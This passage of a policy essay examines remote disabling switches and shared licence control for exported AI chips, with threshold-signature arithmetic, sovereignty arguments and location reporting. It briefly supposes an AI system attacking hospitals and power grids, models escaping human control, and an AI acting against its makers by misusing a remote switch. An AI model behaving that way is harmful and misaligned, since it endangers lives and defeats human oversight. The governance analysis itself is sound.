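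Giving the keys to the buyer's government would remove foreign control most completely. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes chips that need a licence from the country where their owner is meant to use them. If thieves took chips from India to China, the Indian government could stop renewing the licences, but nobody abroad could disable the chips that stayed in India. The scheme would not prevent smuggling that the government itself supported, and it would give the government considerable power over its own companies. If Washington trusts the buyer's government, the scheme could still provide much of the protection against theft without a foreign switch.

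### The arithmetic of shared control

Several countries could share the power to renew licences, so that no one country could stop another's chips. If there are *n* parties and a renewal needs *k* signatures, the number of refusals that will stop the chips is:

refusals needed = *n* − *k* + 1

If the chips need signatures from three of five parties to keep running, any three parties can stop them by refusing to sign. If two signatures are enough, four parties must refuse.

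Signatories can also stop the chips by accident, because a missing signature has the same effect as a refusal. The table assumes that each of the five parties independently misses one renewal in ten. This is pessimistic, but it shows how much the rule matters.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the chips | Chance of an accidental stop at one renewal | Chance of at least one in 60 monthly renewals |
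|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 41% | Almost certain |
| 4 | 2 | 8% | 99% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 40% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.05% | 3% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.001% | 0.06% |

If five parties shared control, any three could deliberately shut down the chips, whether three signatures were needed to issue a stop command or a licence. But a missing signature could stop the chips under a licence, whereas under a stop command it could only help keep them running. Shared control is therefore safer for the buyer with a stop command.

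Political refusals are unlikely to be independent. Suppose the five parties are the United States, the EU, Japan, India and the UAE, and Washington wants to stop India's chips. If a renewal needs three signatures, Washington must persuade the EU and Japan to refuse as well. If a renewal needs only two, Washington must also persuade the UAE. The United States, the EU and Japan all imposed sanctions on Russia within days of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argues that people can act as a team without organising beforehand, as crowds of protesters do. Close allies can do the same, so a buyer needs signatories that are unlikely to turn against it together.

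Even a state with a seat among the signatories may be unable to block a shutdown. In June 2015 the European Central Bank's governing council, which included the head of Greece's central bank, refused to increase emergency lending to Greek banks. Restricting such lending takes a two-thirds majority. The banks closed for three weeks, and the government accepted terms similar to those voters had just rejected in a referendum. Greece remained legally sovereign but had very little control over its banking system.

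*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, so all of them would have to agree before anyone's chips stopped. This would protect buyers well, but any one of those states could also keep a smuggler's chips running. If China were one of them, the scheme could not enforce American export controls.

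If the buyer were one of those states, it could renew its own licences indefinitely. Requiring the buyer's signature on any order to disable its chips would have the same effect. Either way, nobody could use the switch to coerce the buyer or enforce a rule against it, but the switch would still work against anyone who stole the buyer's chips.

If every party could veto renewals, however, one country could threaten to stop everyone's chips unless the others made concessions. A country that had secretly removed the controls from its own chips could shut down everyone else's and keep its own running. The same report proposes letting a smaller group extend existing permissions during a dispute. Ansari notes that nobody has designed shared control in detail. Engineers and governments would still have to decide who stores the keys, who may sign and what happens if a signatory does not reply.

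### The strongest case for a switch

The best argument for a foreign switch is that it might prevent a disaster beyond the buyer's borders. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments should control computing in advance when the possible harm is too large to compensate for afterwards. If an AI system on 20,000 chips in a partner country began to disable hospitals and power grids around the world, that country's government could normally cut the electricity to the data centre. But if the government did not know about the attack, had lost control of the site or supported the attackers, a foreign switch might be the quickest way to stop it, while a ban on selling more chips would not stop it in time.

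Al Ramiah and colleagues want their "pause button" to work earlier, by stopping the training of AI models that could escape human control or help people make biological weapons. The theft of enough chips to train such a model would be another reason for a switch, and a stronger one than lost export revenue.

A state cannot reasonably claim a sovereign right to cause such a disaster. In Pettit's account of free citizens, one person's basic liberties must be compatible with everyone else's. By the same principle, a state's essential freedoms would not include the freedom to endanger other countries. The duty to refuse avoidable subjection therefore does not apply when the subjection protects other people from catastrophe.

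Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or an AI system acting against its makers' wishes, might use a remote switch to disable computing infrastructure, possibly endangering lives. They call such mechanisms highly speculative and think remote enforcement may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high. A switch that could stop an attack could also be used in a trade dispute, unless its design or the rules for its keys prevented this.

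Nuclear technology is only a partial precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with the host state's consent but, as Ansari points out, cannot disable the sites remotely. Sastry and colleagues compare shared control of AI training to the locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working without the right codes. The United States keeps some weapons with such locks in allied countries with their governments' consent, but it owns those weapons, whereas the chips would belong to the buyer.

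Preventing a global disaster is also a poor reason for putting switches only in exported chips. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so the most dangerous AI is at least as likely to run on their chips as on anyone else's. A government with that aim would start with data centres at home. If Washington exempted them, foreign buyers would have good reason to suspect that the switch had another purpose.

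Reciprocal control would be fairer, but it would leave every country exposed to at least one other. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes an arrangement in which each group of countries could disable much of the others' AI computing. Countries that were behind in AI could use this power to make the leaders slow down or share their technology. The United States would probably refuse, because it has the most computing power to lose.

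Multilateral control under narrow rules would be better still. It would apply equally to American chips, cover only computations above an agreed size, and require signatures from several countries that were not close allies. The country whose chips were at risk could argue its case but not block a decision alone. A state that joined would give up some operational control in return for the same limit on everyone else.

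Writing rules that a chip can follow is difficult. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concedes that malicious use often depends on what people do with the results of a computation, which the chip cannot see. Officials would therefore have to make some decisions themselves, and a buyer would again depend on their judgement. The paper suggests that an agreement in which countries only verify each other's conduct may be more stable than one that enforces rules inside the chips, because the others can respond at once if one country cheats.

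### The same test for location-only reporting

A state that relies on its chips for essential functions still relies on them if they report their location. But the sovereignty objection to a foreign switch does not apply to location reporting, because knowing where a chip is does not let anyone stop it unless the chip is also geofenced.

Location reports could still help American officials identify a country's most important data centre and threaten to withhold replacement chips from it. Under Pettit's definition, the threat would be interference, but knowing the location would not.

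Consent is also less of a problem with location reporting, because a buyer that regretted agreeing to it could disconnect its chips from the outside world and keep using them. The buyer might lose access to new chips as a result, which would be a drawback, particularly with only one main source of supply. But it would keep control of the chips it had already paid for.

The remaining reasons to object are secrecy and unequal treatment. An army may not want a foreign agency to know where it keeps its AI chips, and a European government may resent a rule that exempts data centres in the United States. Keeping the detailed records in the buyer's country would address the concern about secrecy. Equal treatment would require the United States to accept similar checks on its own chips. The United States could still look for diverted chips abroad if it made both changes, so a buyer could reasonably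 demand them before agreeing to location reporting.
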